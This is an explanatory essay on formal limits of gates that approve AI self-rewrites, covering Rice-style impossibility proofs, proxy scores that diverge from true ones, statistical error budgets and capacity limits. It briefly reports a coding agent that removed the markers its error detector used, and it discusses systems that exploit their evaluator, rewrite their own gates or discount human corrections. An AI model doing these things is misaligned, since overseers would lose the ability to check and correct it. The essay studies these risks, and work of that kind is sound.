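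AI laboratories now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, though it used its own models to do the ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. This goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in that the successor is a new model with new weights. But the loop involves a whole organisation, where engineers, managers and tests together determine which changes are accepted. The process needs neither a proof that the next model will be better nor an explicit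 model of the system that is improving itself.

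## Can any automatic check guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement?

An ideal automatic check would accept every rewrite that improves a system and reject all others. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and four colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence prove that no automatic check can do this for all programs. A check can still avoid either accepting rewrites that aren't improvements or rejecting ones that are, or it can test for something more limited than real improvement.

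### Sound gates and complete gates

Suppose the gate is a program $V$ that takes the current program $p$ and a candidate $q$, and always stops with a decision. Let $J$ be the true score, which measures what the designers care about and may not be computable. The candidate is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$.

- The gate is **sound** if it accepts only improvements.
- The gate is **complete** if it accepts every improvement.

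Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

To show that no gate has both, take a very simple score. Let $J$ be 1 if a program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise $J$ is 0. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Given the input 0, the candidate $q$ does the following:

1. It runs the gate on $p$ and $q$.
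2. If the gate accepts $q$, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects $q$, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that $q$ can have the copy of its own text that it needs for the first step. The gate always stops, so $q$ does too. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

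The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as a season's harvest, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, version 2 of the greenhouse program could run a copy of the gate on itself and heat properly only if the gate rejected it.

Moser and colleagues state that their proof methods are classical and that, for a fixed $p$, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They present their contribution as the exact model of a gated improvement loop and the concrete candidate that defeats each gate. They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator. The comparison is somewhat loose. The coding agent that removed the markers its error detector relied on didn't need to run the detector inside itself, because the detector was measuring the wrong thing.

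### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

A gate's task might be easier if it only had to find one improvement in a list. Suppose a generator produces an endless list of candidates. A searcher can read the generator's code and must return an improvement from the list if there is one.

This is also impossible in general. The generator can put a program $q$ first and fill the rest of the list with $p$. $q$ computes what the searcher would return for this list, then outputs 0 if the answer is $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns $q$, it has therefore chosen a program that is no better than $p$, and if it returns anything else, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

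Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses ten coins before each decision and is wrong at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and accept the candidate if the gate accepts it for at least half of them. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. The same argument applies to any gate that always halts, whatever the tosses.

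Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, and a system may learn from the gate's past decisions to predict its future ones. The theorems cover only programs that always stop, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. They also give no reason to think the person would decide correctly.

### What time limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the gate only has to apply a limited test. Suppose a program passes if it outputs 1 within a million steps. The gate checks 20 candidates, allowing a fixed time to generate each one and running each for at most a million steps. If the present program fails the test, the gate returns the first candidate that passes.

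This procedure always stops, and any program it returns has a higher test score than the present one. If any of the 20 candidates has a higher score, the procedure finds one, provided that the generator finishes in time. The self-referential candidate $q$ no longer causes trouble, because if $q$ runs the gate, the gate has to run $q$ again, so $q$ uses up its million steps and fails the test.

This fits Schmidhuber's reply to the objection from Rice's theorem. He replied that a machine with a limited lifetime faces a limited number of events. The limits don't have to be constant, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance.

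Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. Their extension requires that the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite, that the agent has limited time for each step, and that the gate can calculate every probability and reward exactly. Even then, there may be too many cases to check in practice.

A similar limit applies to learning from a teacher. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that an agent can certify that it no longer needs the teacher if someone supplies the right specification, but that no general procedure can derive such specifications from arbitrary programs.

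### A rising test score and a falling true score

A gate can judge its test perfectly and still approve one harmful rewrite after another. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score is the number of tasks that a program eventually gets right. The test counts only answers that arrive within the time limit. Each rewrite below makes one slow answer fast and breaks another:

| Version | Right and in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
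|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five rewrites because the test score rises each time, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues give this construction for any even number of tasks. It involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate.

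If the ten tasks were emergencies in which a slow response is still good enough, every approved rewrite would make the greenhouse more dangerous. Designers would probably notice a first version that failed every test, but they could miss the same trade if it affected only a few slow tasks among many.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a much longer time limit, which would reveal that version 5 is worse than version 0. It is still unknown how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these tests.

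### Rejecting good rewrites to stay safe

Soundness matters more for safety, and completeness matters more for performance. When a gate wrongly rejects a rewrite, the system loses an improvement but keeps its present program. This is safe only if the present program is safe, and some of the programs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on self-improvement were not.

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof that the rewrite is an improvement, so it accepts no false improvements if its axioms are true. But a check of this kind is incomplete, and under the simple score used above it misses infinitely many real improvements.

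To see why, let $q$ be a program that always outputs 1. It is better than $p$ exactly when $p$ never outputs 1. By going through all possible proofs, a program could list every $p$ for which the gate would accept $q$. If the list were complete, one could run any program $p$ while checking the list, and eventually $p$ would either output 1 or appear on it. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which is impossible. If only finitely many programs were missing, adding them would complete the list, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

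This argument depends on a score with no time limit, so it doesn't cover a machine with a limited lifetime.

### A lifetime budget for mistakes

Designers can also accept a small, controlled chance of error instead of requiring proof. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which limits the chance of *ever* accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement.

The machine can find candidate rewrites by any method and screen them with a quick test. But the candidate that does best in screening may have been partly lucky, so the machine has to confirm the improvement with fresh data. It fixes the candidate and the rules of the confirmation test before it gets the data.

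Fresh data are not enough if the machine makes many attempts, because small risks add up, as explained earlier. The machine therefore divides a total error budget among all its attempts. For a total of 0.05, it could halve the allowance each time. In the revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues instead use $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ for attempt $k$:

| Attempt | Halving | Wu and colleagues' schedule |
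|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| Sum over all attempts | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The machine therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful rewrite, as long as each test's chance of error stays within its allowance regardless of what happened before. A failed attempt also uses up its allowance.

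In one set of simulations, the test works like a series of bets. The machine starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly compares the two programs. It multiplies the stake by 1.2 when the new program wins and by 0.8 when it loses. If the new program is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40.

At the first attempt, 27 wins in 32 comparisons are enough. At the tenth, the stake has to reach 2,200, so even 32 wins out of 32 would not be enough.

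### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues simulated a program that calculates integrals and repeatedly changes its own settings. In one version of the task, a machine that relied on screening alone accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no harmful changes and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons.

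A simpler gate, which confirmed each candidate with fresh data but had no lifetime budget, did equally well with fewer resources. In a version that required more accurate answers, screening alone made no mistakes. These simulations support using fresh data more strongly than they support using a lifetime budget.

The budget made more difference in simulations with invented rewrites whose effects were known. It cut the share of runs that accepted at least one rewrite by mistake from 3.35–3.95% to 0.2% or less. However, nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of rewrites that had no effect, and the machine's final performance was lower with the budget in all four settings. At the tenth attempt, a small but real improvement passed confirmation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% without the budget.

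Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and let the machine propose two changes to it. Each confirmation used 25,000 comparisons:

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the data used to choose it | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Images that only the new version got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Images that only the old version got right | 954 | 405 |
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |

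On separate images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points. The gate worked as intended, but two decisions are too few to estimate its long-run error rate reliably.

The first version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on another set of images. In the revised version, Wu and colleagues explain that this figure used a different baseline, and they report a gain of 1.5 points for the matched comparison. They treat the earlier learning results as exploratory.

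### What the budget does not control

The most serious gap in the guarantee is that the objective may be wrong. The earlier rewrite that drained the village well would pass this test at any level of confidence, because it does increase the harvest. More data would only strengthen the evidence for accepting it. The guarantee also fails if a rewrite changes the evaluator or if the confirmation data no longer represent the conditions the system works in.

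The test also compares average results, so a rewrite that increased the harvest by 2% but burned down the greenhouse once in 10,000 seasons would still be an improvement on average. The budget is therefore relevant to safety only to the extent that the measured score reflects harm, including rare disasters. Because the test compares the candidate only with the present program, the budget also does not restore the Gödel machine's guarantee about all later rewrites.

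A lifetime budget can also stop improvement. If each test uses at most ten comparisons, each either a win or a loss, a real improvement can be at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely to pass as a change with no effect. Since the allowances add up to 0.05, the machine can expect to accept at most $1{,}024 \times 0.05$, or about 51, rewrites, even if it runs forever. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With 512 comparisons per test, the limit is too large to help predict when improvement would stop. The machine can avoid the limit by collecting more and more evidence for later attempts.

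### How much can a learner change and still generalise?

A learner generalises if what it learned from past cases also works on new ones. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues ask when a learner that rewrites itself is still guaranteed to generalise.

Suppose the greenhouse program uses the night temperature to predict whether a plant will wilt. It calculates a polynomial of the temperature and predicts wilting if the result is positive. With a polynomial of degree $d$, the prediction can change up to $d$ times as the temperature rises, so a polynomial of degree 1 allows only one change. With a high enough degree, the program can fit any set of past records, including random ones.

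The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ or less, it is $d + 1$.

The theorem concerns all the rules that the learner could reach through rewrites it would accept. The learner has a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of cases if and only if this combined family of rules has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version's VC dimension is not enough. A version with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but a learner that could switch between enough such versions could fit anything.

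The proof uses standard results from learning theory. If the dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error measured on $m$ examples is close to the true error for every rule in the family at once. The gap is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

so a rule that does best on enough examples is also nearly the best on new cases.

If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples gives such a guarantee. The family can then label some set of 200 cases in every possible way. If these cases are equally likely and the learner gets 100 examples, it sees at most 100 of the cases, and the labels of the others could be anything. If those labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, so its average error over all 200 is at least 25%. The same construction works for any number of examples.

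Wang and colleagues propose that a rewrite should have to pass two gates:

1. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely measurement error and $\tau$ is the required real improvement.
2. All the new version's rules must belong to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most a limit $K(m)$, which depends on the number of training examples.

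Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1. A rewrite has to reduce the measured error by at least 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. The old version's true error is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the real improvement is at least 1 point. The system can reuse the same validation data many times because $\varepsilon$ covers every rule in the family at once, but the designers must fix the family and the thresholds before they look at the data.

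This works only if the gates stay in place. A learner that is allowed to rewrite them could remove the capacity limit to get a better score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

The theorem is also a poor guide to how an actual learner will perform. Large neural networks often generalise well despite their enormous capacity, so a learner can lose its worst-case guarantee and still be able to learn. To show that a learner will expand without limit, Wang and colleagues assume that its utility function rewards capacity itself. Their results also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, whereas an agent's own actions usually affect what it sees next.

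### Is the capacity limit a safety measure?

The theorem concerns performance. A learner may predict the effects of its actions very accurately and use those predictions to pursue a harmful goal.

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) nevertheless argue that learning ability matters for safety, because people correct a system by giving it new information. They call a system "teachable" if it can still learn from such corrections after any self-modification its designers permit. A system with too much capacity might treat a correction as an isolated exception. For example, if the grower objected to overheating on a Tuesday, the greenhouse program might learn to avoid it only on Tuesdays.

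This argument is plausible, but the capacity limit addresses only part of the danger. Wang and colleagues also worry that a system might delete concepts it needs to understand a correction, or give human feedback less and less weight. A capacity limit would prevent neither, so they also propose a minimum level of learning ability and some protected capacity reserved for future corrections.
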